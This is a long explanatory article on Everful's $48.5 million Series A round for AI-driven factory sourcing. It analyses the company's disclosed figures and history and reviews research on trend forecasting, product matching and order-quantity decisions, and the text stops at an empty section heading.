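# Everful's $48.5 million funding round and its AI agents for buying from factories

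## The funding round and the company

Everful is a San Francisco company that sells factory-made goods to small retailers and brands. It handles sourcing for them, which means finding a maker for a product, agreeing terms, and getting the goods made, checked and delivered. Big retailers hire overseas teams to do this. Everful hands much of the work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that take a series of actions, such as searching and sending messages, towards a goal.

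On 19 November 2026 Everful (2026) announced a Series A round of $48.5 million, led by Vertex Ventures Southeast Asia & India and January Capital. Vertex is an early-stage venture capital firm whose past investments include the ride-hailing company Grab, and January Capital is a Singapore firm that has backed more than 60 technology companies. Earlier investors Square Peg and Lightspeed also took part. Everful plans to use the money to grow in the United States, its largest market, and in Europe. It will also spend on its AI agents, on fulfilment (storing, packing and shipping goods) and on what it calls its world model of commerce, the data and software it uses to link customer demand to factories and delivery.

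A Series A is normally a young company's first large sale of shares to venture capital firms, after one or more smaller "seed" rounds that pay for a first product. The company issues new shares and the investors buy them, so the cash usually goes into the business. A lead investor negotiates the price, and the other firms generally join on the same terms. The letter shows the order of the rounds but is a poor guide to their size. Trendsi, another company that connects small sellers with suppliers, raised $25 million in a Series A led by Lightspeed, according to TechCrunch's *Trendsi secures $25M to help sellers and manufacturers predict demand*. Everful's round is almost twice as large.

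Everful did not publish a valuation, the price that the investors put on the whole company, so outsiders can't work out what share they bought. Private companies don't have to disclose their valuations, and many don't. But Chowdhry (2025), in *LightSource*, reported that a maker of purchasing software for large companies had raised $33 million at a valuation of $130 million, with Lightspeed again among the lead investors.

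The announcement also doesn't give the size of Everful's earlier funding. There was at least one earlier round, because Alex Rankin, a partner at January Capital, says in the announcement that the firm has backed the two founders since their first round. That makes January Capital a returning investor too, although the company uses the words "existing investors" only for Square Peg and Lightspeed. Vertex appears to be the only new investor of the four. Its willingness to co-lead is better evidence of outside confidence than the returning investors' participation, because firms that already own part of a company have a stake in seeing it funded.

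Almost everything public about the round comes from the company's press release. In *Everful raises $48.5M for AI agents that source products from factories*, published the same day on the news site The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026) repeated the release's figures for shipments, factories and revenue but warned that they had no independent confirmation. Stanciuc also compared the round with two others in the supply chain: $75 million for Freehand, whose agents manage company spending, and $14.5 million for Plato, which automates wholesale trade. EconoTimes' *Everful Raises $48.5 Million to Expand AI Retail Sourcing* (2026) also drew on the release but added, crediting the technology news site TechCrunch, that the factories are Chinese and that the European expansion will concentrate on the UK, France and Italy. Everful's release names no country of manufacture, which is an odd omission for a buyer,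 since import duty depends on where the goods come from.

### Buying from a distant factory without Everful

A gift shop that wants to add inexpensive earrings can most easily buy them from a wholesaler in its own country. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, describes a wholesale business as one that buys large quantities from a manufacturer and sells them to retailers. The shop can order a few of each style and have them within days, but it pays the wholesaler's margin and can choose only from what the wholesaler has chosen to buy.

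A shop that looks further up the supply chain will often find a trading company, a firm that resells factory goods and may present itself as the factory. Trading companies can be useful because they can combine small orders from several makers into one shipment. But a shop that mistakes one for the factory pays a markup it does not know about, and when something goes wrong with a batch, its contact has no control over the production line.

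The shop can also hire a human sourcing agent, a person or firm that buys on its behalf. Many work close to the factories and markets. Jingsourcing, for example, has its jewellery business across the road from the trade market in Yiwu, a city in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. According to VOI's *AI Agents Help Chinese Merchants Break into the World Market*, Yiwu has the largest wholesale market for small goods in the world, with about 2.1 million types of product sold to 233 countries and regions. In *One-stop Jewelry Wholesale from China*, Jingsourcing offers to compare styles on site, bargain over the price, and inspect appearance, materials, colour, weight and packaging. These tasks make up most of the job Everful wants its software to do.

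Or the shop can write to factories itself and settle the price, a sample, the plating, the packaging, the payment and the shipping date, usually by message and often in a second language and across time zones. It may do this with several factories before finding one that suits. Pulse 2.0's *Cavela* reports that traditional sourcing can take six months or more. That figure comes from coverage of a rival to Everful, which sells a replacement for traditional sourcing and so has reason to describe it as slow. Still, buyers' behaviour fits the general picture. *Cavela lands $6.6M to help brands beat pre-tariff manufacturing costs* (Temkin, 2025) reports that Anthony Sardain, Cavela's founder, told TechCrunch that many brands find one supplier and never leave for fear of losing it. Fewer would stay if looking for a second factory were easy.

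All of these routes involve a minimum order, the smallest quantity of a product that a seller will accept. Factories set minimums because setting up each new design takes time and materials, whether they then make fifty pieces or five thousand. Jingsourcing quotes 30 cents to $2 a piece for basic fashion jewellery and mentions runs from 100 pieces to 100,000. Suppose the gift shop wants 20 styles of earring and has to take 100 pairs of each. At the top price the bill is $4,000 before freight and duty. Plenty of shops could afford that, but selling 2,000 pairs at five a day would take more than a year, and by then some of the styles will have gone out of fashion. The same quantity of sterling silver necklaces, which Jingsourcing prices at $5 to $6 each, would tie up $10,000 to $12,000.

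Everful bases its case on the same complaint, arguing that most retailers and brands buy through layers of middlemen and long email threads. It says minimum order sizes reduce their margins and leave them with stock that nobody wants any more.

### What Everful sells

Everful offers wholesale, dropshipping and customisation. A wholesale customer orders stock and resells it. With dropshipping, the supplier sends goods straight to the shopper, and the retailer never holds them. Customisation lets a brand have a product altered or made to its own design. Everful advertises low minimum orders for all three but gives no number, so a shop would have to compare individual products to find out how low the minimums are.

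Everful attributes the low minimums to changes at the factories. It says they have digitised quickly, and that many now hold ready stock, which can ship at once, while others produce in small batches. This is plausible for wholesale and dropshipping. Once a factory has paid the set-up cost for a batch of earrings and made them, selling ten pairs instead of a hundred costs it little beyond the extra handling. Low minimums are harder to achieve for customised goods, because ready stock does not help a brand that wants its own clasp or colour. The factory has to be willing to make a short run at a tolerable price.

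Everful also takes charge of delivery. Kevin Han, one of the founders, contrasts it with software companies: "We don't build tools that leave the work to the customer." When a shop orders goods, Everful's agents find and vet the factory and handle the messages, and the company carries out inspections and ships the order. For the buyer, this makes Everful much closer to a wholesaler with a lot of software than to a software supplier.

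Jessica Koh, an executive at Vertex, says in the announcement that Everful delivers "at factory prices". Everful has to pay for inspectors, shipping and staff, so it must earn something on each order, whether through a markup, a separate fee or a factory discount that it keeps at least part of. The announcement does not specify which. Vertex has just bought shares in Everful, and Koh's claim is best read as a promise that a shop can test by getting a quote elsewhere for the same item.

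### From A-Sourced to Everful

Everful began as A-Sourced, with a different plan. On 26 February 2024 the venture capital firm Peak XV, formerly Sequoia Capital India, announced that A-Sourced had joined Spark, its programme for women who found companies. Peak XV's *Welcoming 16 Innovative Founders to Spark 03* (2024) described it as "an AI-powered consignment platform". A fuller profile, Peak XV's *Sisi Song*, gives the aim as removing the need for wholesalers, so that retailers could source and customise products directly from manufacturers at factory prices. Inc42's *Meet The 14 Startups Part of Peak XV’s Third Cohort of Spark* listed the company as "yet to be launched" and classed it as software as a service, meaning programs rented out over the internet.

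Spark gave each startup a $100,000 grant, mentoring, and more than $1 million in credits and discounts from other companies. Peak XV took no shares in exchange for the grant, so the programme does not make it an owner of Everful. Everful does not list Peak XV among its backers.

At some point after that, the company traded as Factory Price Jewelry. It calls itself "Everful (formerly Factory Price Jewelry)" in App Store's *Everful Wholesale*, the download page for its iPhone app. The same page lists the seller as ASourced Inc., which ties the present brand to the project of early 2024. URLert's *Community Intel & Discussions*, a site where people report suspicious web addresses, also records the former name and describes a wholesale marketplace for jewellery, fashion and home goods. It shows a date of September 2025, apparently when someone registered the web address, which would make the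 Everful name little more than a year old at the time of the funding round.

The dates are reasonably consistent. Everful says it was founded in 2024 and launched less than two and a half years before the announcement, so it cannot have launched before late May 2024, about three months after Peak XV listed it as unlaunched. Complaints, court cases and customs records from before autumn 2025 may well appear under Factory Price Jewelry, and formal documents under ASourced Inc., so a shop looking for such records should search under all the company's names.

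The company no longer mentions consignment when it describes its business. Under consignment, a shop takes goods without paying upfront, pays the supplier for whatever it sells and returns the rest. The change matters most for the gift shop's worry about who ends up with unsold earrings. The table shows how these arrangements usually work, though Everful's terms may differ in detail.

| Arrangement | When the shop pays | Where the goods wait | Who is left with unsold goods |
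|---|---|---|---|
| Consignment | After a shopper buys | In the shop | The supplier |
| Wholesale | At or soon after the order | In the shop | The shop |
| Dropshipping | After a shopper buys | With the supplier | The supplier |
| Customisation | Often partly before production | In the shop | The shop, with goods made for it alone |

The original plan would have removed that risk for the shop while still letting it display the goods. Wholesale with low minimums only reduces the risk. Dropshipping removes it but leaves the shop with nothing on the shelf, which suits an online seller far better than a gift shop on a high street. Everful did not explain the change in its announcement. The reason may be that a factory in China that sent earrings on consignment to hundreds of small foreign shops would wait months for its money, and returning a box of unsold $1 earrings could cost more than the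 earrings are worth.

The company's attitude to wholesalers has changed too. A-Sourced proposed to eliminate them, but the app is now called Everful Wholesale and is presented to customers as their "onestop wholesale partner". The company has arguably taken the wholesaler's place in the supply chain rather than removed it. Whether shops gain depends on how much less Everful keeps than the firms it replaces, and it has not published its margin.

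Everful still makes two promises from its first plan, customisation and factory prices. Its range has grown far beyond jewellery, and it says its catalogue now has more than 20 million items. The app works in English, Dutch, French, German, Greek, Italian and Spanish, which is consistent with the reported plans for the UK, France and Italy. Its perfect App Store score is based on three ratings, too few to count as evidence.

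### The founders

Sisi Song, the chief executive, came from investing. She was a vice president at Bessemer Venture Partners, where she worked with commerce, AI and cloud software companies. Before founding the company, she also spent four years at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, and worked at the bank JP Morgan. Everful calls her a former Alibaba executive, and Peak XV says her work there concerned investment around Alibaba's cloud computing business in the West. Her experience of selling goods came from side projects. She started an online shop for pet accessories, and she led what the profile calls "overseas retailer acquisitions" for a friend's jewellery factory, which presumably meant signing up foreign shops as customers. The jewellery project may have led to Factory Price Jewelry, though neither Song nor Peak XV makes that connection in these accounts.

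According to Everful, Kevin Han's background is in image recognition. Amazon bought his previous startup, Orbeus, which started in 2012 and was based in Sunnyvale, California, according to VentureBeat. Its two products were PhotoTime, a phone app that tagged what was in a user's pictures, and ReKognition, a service that let other developers add face and object recognition to their own software. As an example of how ReKognition could be used, Fortune (2016) described an advertising screen in a shop that would detect whether the people nearby were men or women and change its pitch to match.

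Amazon did not announce its purchase of Orbeus at the time. Bloomberg reported it in April 2016, in a story carried by Digital Commerce 360, citing an unnamed person who said the deal took place in the autumn of 2015. Bloomberg also found that an Amazon subsidiary held the startup's web address. VentureBeat reported that Amazon had hired nearly all of Orbeus's employees, but could not learn the terms of the deal. Biometric Update's *AI-based image recognition startup Orbeus quietly acquired by Amazon last fall* reported that Orbeus had raised just under $2 million and that the purchase price was unknown. The sale may have been a triumph for Orbeus, but companies also buy small startups mainly to employ their engineers, and the public information doesn't show which was the case here.

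Everful is the only source for Han's role in Orbeus. VentureBeat names Yi Li as chief executive and Wang Meng as a co-founder and the chief technology officer. IT History Society's *Orbeus Inc* also lists Li as chief executive, but it gives the founders as Tianqiang Liu and Meng Wang and does not mention Han. This omission is weak evidence against him, because the society took its entry from LinkedIn and such lists are often incomplete. An investor or a large customer could settle the point by asking him what he did there. The experience would be relevant if Everful describes it accurately, because the company says it uses computer vision alongside language models to read factories' untidy product data, and much of what a factory publishes about an earring is a photograph.

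## What Everful's figures imply

When it announced the round, Everful said it ships more than 5 million pieces a month, works with more than 30,000 factories, lists more than 20 million items and has customers in over 60 countries. It also said it is "on track" to reach $100 million in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. If these figures are right, simple division shows what kind of business Everful runs.

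Annualised revenue is revenue over a short recent period, scaled up to a full year. A company that takes $8.33 million in December can report $100 million annualised, whatever it took in the other eleven months. If, for illustration, Everful took $2 million in January 2026 and its monthly revenue rose steadily to $8.33 million in December, its actual sales for the year would be about $62 million. Shops stock up for Christmas in the autumn, so multiplying a good October by twelve would also overstate what a wholesaler could expect over a full year. Everful hasn't said which period it will use, and the $100 million was still a forecast when the company announced it.

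### Revenue per piece

A revenue rate of $100 million a year is $8.33 million a month, or about $1.67 per piece for 5 million pieces. This suggests that Everful mostly sells very cheap goods, such as earrings and hair clips.

The true average in November was probably lower, because Everful was already shipping more than 5 million pieces a month but expected to reach the $100 million rate only by year-end. If its revenue was running at $80 million a year, the average was at most $1.33. Some products could also sell for far more than the average. For example, 4.75 million trinkets at $1 and 250,000 bags at $14 would bring in roughly $100 million a year. Everful also doesn't define a piece, so a card of six pairs of earrings could count as one, six or twelve.

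### Pieces and items per factory

Five million pieces a month across 30,000 factories is an average of about 167 each, not much more than the smallest run Jingsourcing mentions for fashion jewellery, which is 100 pieces. At $1.67 a piece, the average factory would account for $278 of Everful's monthly revenue and receive only part of that, which is not enough to pay one worker in most places.

The most likely explanation is that a minority of the factories make most of the goods and that Everful barely uses the rest. If 3,000 factories supplied 90% of the pieces, they would each ship 1,500 a month on average, and the other 27,000 would average fewer than 19. The published figures don't show how uneven the split is. But they do mean that the gift shop shouldn't take much comfort from the total of 30,000, because it needs to know how often Everful has bought from the one factory that will make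 its earrings.

The catalogue averages about 667 items per factory, but how large that is depends on what Everful counts as an item. One of its necklace listings covers three colours and six patterns, including a star, a moon and a butterfly. If Everful counts every combination of colour and pattern, that listing could account for 18 items. If all its listings were like that, the 20 million items would come from about 1.1 million listings. Two factories may also offer the same design, which would make the catalogue look more varied than it is.

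Everful ships one piece a month for every four items it lists. Even if no two pieces were alike, three-quarters of the catalogue would go unsold in any given month. The real unsold share must be higher, because shops usually buy several of a style. If each item that sold averaged ten pieces, only 500,000 items would sell in a month, or 2.5% of the catalogue.

A mostly unsold catalogue isn't necessarily a problem for Everful. Listing an item costs little, and the factory may hold the stock or not have made it yet. But the ratio limits one of the company's main claims. Kevin Han says every order, inspection and delivery adds data to the world model, so the system improves with each transaction. On these figures, orders would provide plenty of data about the best sellers and almost none about most other items, unless the software can use sales of one pair of hoops to predict sales of a similar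 pair.

The number of countries is of very little use because a single customer is enough to add a country to the list. The average of about 83,000 pieces per country is meaningless because the United States is the largest market and Everful hasn't published the US share.

### Gross and net revenue

Everful doesn't explain what it counts as revenue, and different accounting methods could produce figures several times apart. Suppose the gift shop pays $100 for a box of earrings and $85 of that goes to the factory. A company that buys the earrings and resells them normally records the full $100 (gross revenue). A company that only arranges the sale, as many online marketplaces do, records the $15 it keeps as commission (net revenue). Under US accounting rules, the choice depends mainly on whether the company controls the goods before the customer gets them. Signs of control include responsibility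 for supplying the goods, the risk of holding unsold stock and the freedom to set the price.

Everful reports only "annualized revenue", while some startups specify that their figure is gross. In HRTech Cube's *Brix Launches AI Agents and Global Headhunter Network*, the recruitment company Brix reports more than $50 million in "annualized gross revenue". Brix also runs payroll, so its total may include wages that it passes on to workers.

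If Everful's $100 million is the full price of the goods, the key figure is its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods and other direct costs such as freight. If the $100 million is commission, the goods must be worth far more. The margins and commission rate in this table are examples, since Everful has published neither.

| What the $100 million is | Value of goods sold in a year | Average price per piece | Left for Everful |
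|---|---|---|---|
| Full price, with a 20% gross margin | $100 million | $1.67 | $20 million |
| Full price, with a 40% gross margin | $100 million | $1.67 | $40 million |
| A 15% commission | $667 million | $11.11 | $100 million |

The amount in the last column has to cover staff, software, marketing and any other costs that Everful doesn't count as direct. On the first reading, it is 33 cents a piece at the lower margin and 67 cents at the higher one. That is very little if a person has to spend even a few minutes on a small order. The gift shop's order of 20 earring styles, at ten pairs each, would leave Everful with $67 or $133 before the cost of handling any complaints.

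Prices elsewhere fit the first reading better. At $1.67, the average piece falls within Jingsourcing's range for basic fashion jewellery. Another vendor's page, Ship4wd's *Cold style full diamond long necklace earrings halter one-piece one-piece earrings*, lists earrings at 94 cents each for small orders and 68 cents above 600 pieces. An average of $11 would be about double Jingsourcing's price for silver necklaces and not far below the $13.50 it quotes for a silver bracelet set with crystals. The necklace in Everful's own listing is made of much cheaper materials, mainly alloy and copper, with zircon and freshwater pearl.

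Everful sells more than jewellery, though, and homeware or clothing could raise the average. If half of its pieces were jewellery at $1.50, the other half would have to average about $21 for the overall average to reach $11. A company selling coats and lamps could manage that, but it seems unlikely for one that grew out of Factory Price Jewelry.

Everful's role in inspecting and delivering the goods also points towards resale. URLert calls the company a "marketplace", which would suit a commission, but people use the word loosely and URLert is a weak source. Everful's terms of sale are better evidence. If under those terms Everful or ASourced Inc. is the seller, sets the price and is liable for refunds, the $100 million is probably gross. If the factory is the seller and Everful is its agent, a commission is much more likely.

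For now, it seems more likely that Everful's figures are gross, meaning they count the full price of orders, and that the company keeps perhaps $20 million to $40 million a year. It may also use different methods for different services, such as recording the full price of wholesale orders but only a fee on some dropshipping.

### How the round compares

The round is large for a Series A. *Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), a quarterly review of American venture capital, put the median Series A at $19.4 million in the first half of 2026, up from $14 million in 2025. The median is the middle round when all are ranked by size, so a few enormous deals barely move it. A later edition, cited in Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026), gave $17.4 million for the first three quarters. Everful raised almost 2.8 times that.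 Its round was also about a fifth larger than the median Series B in the first half, which was $40 million.

AI companies tend to raise more, so they make a fairer comparison. Their median Series A was $22 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to altshare's *The State of Private Funding A 2022*. Everful's round is 2.2 times that, but well below the largest. In one Fortune newsletter in November 2025, Garfinkle (2025) listed two Series A rounds of $100 million each, one for a maker of AI servers and the other for Wonderful, which sells AI agents to large companies.

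Everful's revenue is more unusual for this stage than its funding. Help Net Security reported that the investment firm DataTribe now expects a strong Series A candidate to have about $3 million in annual recurring revenue, up from a rule of thumb of $1 million a few years ago. Recurring revenue usually comes from subscriptions, which continue until the customer cancels, whereas a shop chooses whether to place each order for earrings. A software company also keeps most of what it charges. Even so, a 20% margin on $100 million would leave Everful with $20 million, more than six times DataTribe's figure.

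### What Everful has not disclosed

Everful's valuation would show whether investors priced it as a software company or as a wholesaler, which can make a very large difference. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), based on startups that track their shares with its software, put the median Series A valuation at $55 million for companies outside AI and $300 million for those building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026) reported a smaller gap for AI companies as a whole, with valuations before the new money about double those of other companies at Series A.

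*Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B* (Walker, 2026) found that the median software startup sold 18% of itself in a seed round and 12% to 13% in a Series B. If Everful sold between 12% and 18%, investors valued it at roughly $270 million to $400 million including the new cash, or about three or four times its forecast revenue. That seems cheap for a fast-growing company if the $100 million was nearly all commission, and more reasonable if most of the money goes on to factories. This adds a little support for the gross reading, but it rests on a guess about the share sold.

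The gross margin would show how much of a shop's payment Everful keeps, and so how far its prices may be above the factory prices it promises. The App Store page advertises "transparent pricing", but a shop can see every price in a catalogue without learning what the factory charged. The margin would also show whether Everful can afford to fix problems with orders.

The number of customers would indicate whether Everful mainly serves small shops or large brands. With 10,000 customers, the average one would take 500 pieces and bring in about $830 a month, as one would expect from small shops. With 100 customers, each would take 50,000 pieces and bring in about $83,000 a month, and losing a few large brands could badly hurt the company. AppGoblin, a site that estimates app use, put the iPhone app at about 150 installs and 32 monthly users in May 2026, so nearly all orders must come through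 the website or some other route, and app use can't indicate how many customers Everful has.

The repeat-order rate would probably be the most useful figure for a shop deciding whether to try Everful. Advertising and discounts can produce a first order, but a shop that comes back after three months has seen the goods, displayed them and found that people buy them. Everful could publish the share of customers who order again within, say, six months, separating wholesale from dropshipping.

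At a 5% return rate, 250,000 of the 5 million pieces shipped each month would come back. A low return rate would not necessarily mean good quality, because few shops will send a faulty $1.67 necklace back overseas. Refunds and complaints per order would be a better measure.

Everful's headcount would be a test of Sisi Song's claim that AI lets the company "turn that team into software". If Everful keeps $20 million a year and employs 100 people, that is $200,000 per person. With 1,000 employees it would be $20,000 per person, and Everful would look a lot like a traditional sourcing firm with good software. The count would have to include contractors and agency workers, since a company can shrink its payroll by moving the same work to them.

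The share of work done without people would test the claim more directly, but only if Everful defined it clearly. An agent may draft a message to a factory that an employee then checks and sends, and Everful could count that message as automated or not. The share of orders that go from purchase to delivery without an employee intervening would be harder to inflate, although it will stay well below 100% for goods that a person has to inspect.

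## Choosing what to stock and how much to order

A shop has to pick a product before looking for a factory. Everful says its AI agents help by identifying products that are becoming popular, but it hasn't explained how. Published research on shopping search and sales forecasting suggests how such software could work and how often each step goes wrong.

### Spotting a rising product

The software first needs signs of what people are starting to want. *Agentic Personalized Fashion Recommendation in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) lists several, including influencers who set off small trends on social media, fashion editors, runway shows and near-real-time trend data. A wholesaler can add data from its own orders. The software then looks more at how fast interest is growing than at how much there already is. The gift shop's owner already knows that hoops are popular, but may not know that weekly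 posts about bow-shaped earrings have gone from 200 to 800 in a month.

A new product has no sales history, so some forecasting methods start from its picture. The survey *New Fashion Products Performance Forecasting* (2025) describes one that needs only a single photograph. Software derives descriptive tags from the photograph, searches the web for images that carried those tags in earlier periods, and measures how closely the new product resembles the images from each period. If the resemblance is stronger for more recent periods, the style is probably coming into fashion.

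Attention on social media is hard to predict, though. In *Forecasting the Buzz*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how many views 7,532 hashtags would get on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They had a language model explain why each hashtag might spread, given its topic, audience and time of posting, and fed the explanation to a conventional statistical model. The best version's ranking of the hashtags had a correlation of 0.387 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The best conventional model scored 0.332 without the explanations, and language models asked for a number directly scored below 0.08.

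Those language models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and newer ones may do better. The test was also unusually hard because every hashtag in it had already trended. The software had to rank hits against each other, which is more difficult than telling hits from flops.

Forecasts of actual sales can use the histories of similar products. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined a new product's description, the past sales curves of similar products and any early sales of the new product. On weekly sales of 86 Intel processors, the average error was about 15% smaller than that of the best earlier method, both for the first eight weeks ahead and for the next eight. In a second test, on the popularity of downloadable AI models, the error rose by 13% when the researchers removed the histories of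 similar products and by 5% when they removed the descriptions.

The result is about processors, and fashion may be much less regular. But if it carries over to earrings, Everful would learn more about a new pair from its records of how earlier bow earrings sold than from a detailed description.

### Matching it to a factory's item

Suppose the gift shop has found a picture of the bow earrings and wants to know which factories sell them. A neural network can turn the picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers. After training, the network tends to produce similar lists for similar pictures. Other networks do the same for text. Xu and colleagues, for example, turned each hashtag into 768 numbers.

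Software can then compare two vectors using cosine similarity. It multiplies their corresponding numbers, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. If each vector had only two numbers, the shop's picture might be (3, 4) and a factory's listing (4, 3). The sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A listing at (4, −3) would score 0. Real systems index the vectors to avoid comparing each new picture with the whole catalogue.

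Online shops already offer searches of this kind. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) describes a working system that lets shoppers search with a picture and some text. The software can distinguish a princess-style children's dress from an ordinary one in the same category.

Similar products aren't always the same product, so a catalogue needs a second check. *Retrieve, Match, Escalate* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the delivery company DoorDash links merchants' product records to a catalogue of tens of millions of products. A search by text, image and barcode picks 20 candidates for each record. A small model that reads only text then scores every pair, accepting clear matches and rejecting clear mismatches. The doubtful pairs go to an AI agent that can look at the photographs and search the web. The agent costs about 7,000 times as much per pair as the small model, so DoorDash can't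 use it for every pair. At 20 candidates each, a catalogue of 20 million items would produce 400 million pairs.

In the harder of two tests, the right product was among the 20 candidates 93% of the time. On difficult pairs, an agent built on GPT-5.4 was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for trained staff. An independent panel settled disagreements between the agent and the staff. The researchers assumed both were right whenever they agreed, which probably inflates both scores slightly.

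One difficult pair was two six-quart Dutch ovens with almost identical names. A staff member and an auditor had both called them a match, but the agent looked up the barcode and found that one was stainless steel and the other enamelled cast iron.

Factory earrings are likely to be harder to identify, because an unbranded pair often has no barcode. The software would have to rely more on images, and in DoorDash's harder test, image search alone found only 0.4% of the right products. It could recognise a brand's packaging but couldn't read the small print that distinguishes one flavour from another. Images should work better for jewellery, which has little small print, but a photograph still won't show whether the metal under the plating is brass or silver.

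*PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Alibaba's researchers, reports a test much closer to Everful's problem. The researchers gave ten models pairs of online listings and asked whether both listings showed the same design, and whether they showed the same variant, down to colour and size. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 80.9% on designs and 74.9% on variants, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers picked pairs that two earlier matching systems had both got wrong, so everyday listings should be easier.

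The types of error are more useful to a buyer than the averages. Gemini wrongly matched 29% of the pairs that were different designs, which could leave the gift shop with the wrong earrings. On variants, it missed 44% of the true matches, which would leave duplicates in a catalogue.

Sellers' wording causes some of these errors. In a related task, the models had to name the rule that made two listings different, or answer that none applied. When the listings matched, hiding their titles raised average accuracy from 48% to 72%, because the models had been treating harmless differences in wording as real ones. But when the titles named different products, hiding them cut accuracy from 87% to 13%, so a matching system can't simply ignore what sellers write.

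The software can merge listings of the same item into one entry with several offers. Otherwise the gift shop's search could return a page of identical bows from thirty factories. Ranking the offers is comparatively easy. The software removes any that would arrive too late or have too high a minimum, then sorts the rest by price including delivery, perhaps adjusted for each factory's quality score. If the shop wants 20 pairs next week, the software should show ready stock at $1.60 a pair with a minimum of ten, rather than a $1.20 pair with a minimum of 500 that takes three weeks to make.

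### The world model claim

Everful says its agents find trending products using its world model, which links customer demand to factories and delivery. AI researchers generally use "world model" more specifically, for a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. Before a robot pushes or lifts a cup, it can use a world model to estimate what each action would do. The equivalent for Everful would be software that predicts how many more earrings a shop would sell at $18 than at $20, or how much later an order would arrive if the shop doubled it.

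An ordinary database could also fit Everful's description. It could list last week's best sellers, the factories that make them and the usual shipping times, and a shop might find it very useful. But it would only retrieve stored records, so it would be little help with a style that nobody had sold before.

Everful could show that its system can predict sales by publishing forecasts it made before the sales happened, including some for new products. A suitable measure is weighted absolute percentage error, which *FARE* (2026), a study of retail forecasting, defines as the sum of the misses divided by total sales. If Everful forecast sales of 100 and 60 for two earring designs and shops sold 80 of each, the misses would total 40 and the error would be 40/160, or 25%. Everful would also need to publish the error of a crude method for comparison, such as assuming that a new design will sell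 as well as the average design of its type.

A real forecast can include looking things up. FARE, for example, retrieves past sales patterns with a similar shape and uses them to adjust a prediction. The result should beat the crude method, and continue to beat it when conditions change. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of forecasting software, scores "Replay" and "Novel" futures separately, and every model's skill fell on the novel ones as the number of outside factors grew. Everful's claim would be much stronger if its forecasts stayed accurate through a price rise or a new tariff unlike anything in its data.

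Forecasts also have to lead to good orders. In *LLM-SAA*, Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate quantities such as customer demand, then chose the best decision based on those estimates. The estimates were useful when real data was scarce, and were sometimes competitive with a small sample of real observations. But the researchers also found that statistically more accurate estimates don't always lead to better decisions. The most convincing evidence would therefore be a comparison of how much money shops make, and how much stock they have left over, when they follow Everful's suggestions and when similar shops choose for themselves. Everful's announcement includes no such comparison and no figures for forecast accuracy.

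### How much to order

Even a good forecast leaves a range of possible sales. Suppose the gift shop can sell a necklace for $20 and thinks demand over the season is equally likely to be 50, 150 or 300. Unsold necklaces are worth nothing. One factory charges $4 each but has a minimum order of 500. Another charges $5 each and sells batches of 50, which the shop can reorder as it runs out. The table gives the profit in each case, before freight and other costs.

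| Order | Demand of 50 | Demand of 150 | Demand of 300 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at once, at $4 | −$1,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| 300 at once, at $5 | −$500 | $1,500 | $4,500 | $1,833 |
| 150 at once, at $5 | $250 | $2,250 | $2,250 | $1,583 |
| Batches of 50, at $5 | $750 | $2,250 | $4,500 | $2,500 |

The cheaper necklace is the worst buy on average. The shop can sell at most 300 of the 500 pieces, so at least 200 will go to waste, at a cost of $800. Small batches nearly double the average profit and turn the worst case from a $1,000 loss into a $750 profit. They remain more profitable on average until their price reaches $12 each. At that price, the shop makes $8 on each necklace and sells about 167 on average, which gives the same $1,333 average profit as the cheaper necklace.

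If the shop can't reorder, it has to solve the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Baek and colleagues define the problem by two costs, the cost of having one item too few and the cost of having one too many. For the $5 necklace, having one too few loses $15 of profit and having one too many wastes $5. Dividing the first cost by the sum of the two gives 15/20, or 75%. The shop should order the smallest quantity that has at least a 75% chance of covering demand. An order of 150 is enough in two cases out of three, or 67%, so the shop should order 300.

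Each necklace from the 151st to the 300th sells only if demand reaches 300, which has a one-in-three chance. It therefore brings in $6.67 on average and costs $5, so it is worth buying. If each cost more than $6.67, the best single order would fall to 150.

This rule gives the highest average profit, but a small shop may reasonably prefer a safer order. Buying 150 instead of 300 lowers its average profit by $250 but improves the worst case from a $500 loss to a $250 profit. A shop that can't afford to lose $500 should probably take the smaller order.

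The advantage of batches depends on reorders arriving in time. Suppose the shop keeps running out and loses half of all sales after the first 50. Its average profit drops to $1,625, ignoring any part-sold batches, and ordering 300 at the start would have earned more. The shop also has to know when to stop reordering. If it always buys one batch too many, its profit falls by $250 whatever the demand, though its average of $2,250 is still the best in the table.

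In practice the gift shop won't know its three demand figures or how likely each one is. This makes a small first batch more valuable, because it also tests demand. If 50 necklaces sell in a week, the shop learns how quickly its own customers buy them, which it couldn't learn from a trend report.

### Ready stock and small batches

Everful credits its low minimums to ready stock and small-batch production, but it gives no figures for how many of its factories offer either.

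Ready stock suits a shop that wants to test a product quickly, but it can run out. A factory may have made 400 necklaces for a customer who cancelled and have no plans to make more, so a shop that sells its first batch might not be able to reorder. Before relying on reorders, the shop should ask how many are left and whether the factory will make more at the same price.

Small-batch production avoids that problem, but each run has a set-up cost. A set-up cost of $56 adds 11 cents a piece to a run of 500 and $1.12 to a run of 50, which would account for the $1 gap between the two necklaces. If the set-up cost were $400, the necklace that costs $4 in a run of 500 would cost $11.20 in a run of 50, just under the $12 limit. If it were above about $444, the large order would be better on average, but would still carry the risk of a heavy loss.

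Small batches are therefore most practical for designs that use a factory's existing tools and materials, since a new mould could make them too expensive. Several small parcels also usually cost more per piece to ship than one large one. The shop should add this extra freight cost to the price before comparing it with the $12 limit.

### Late trends and crowded products

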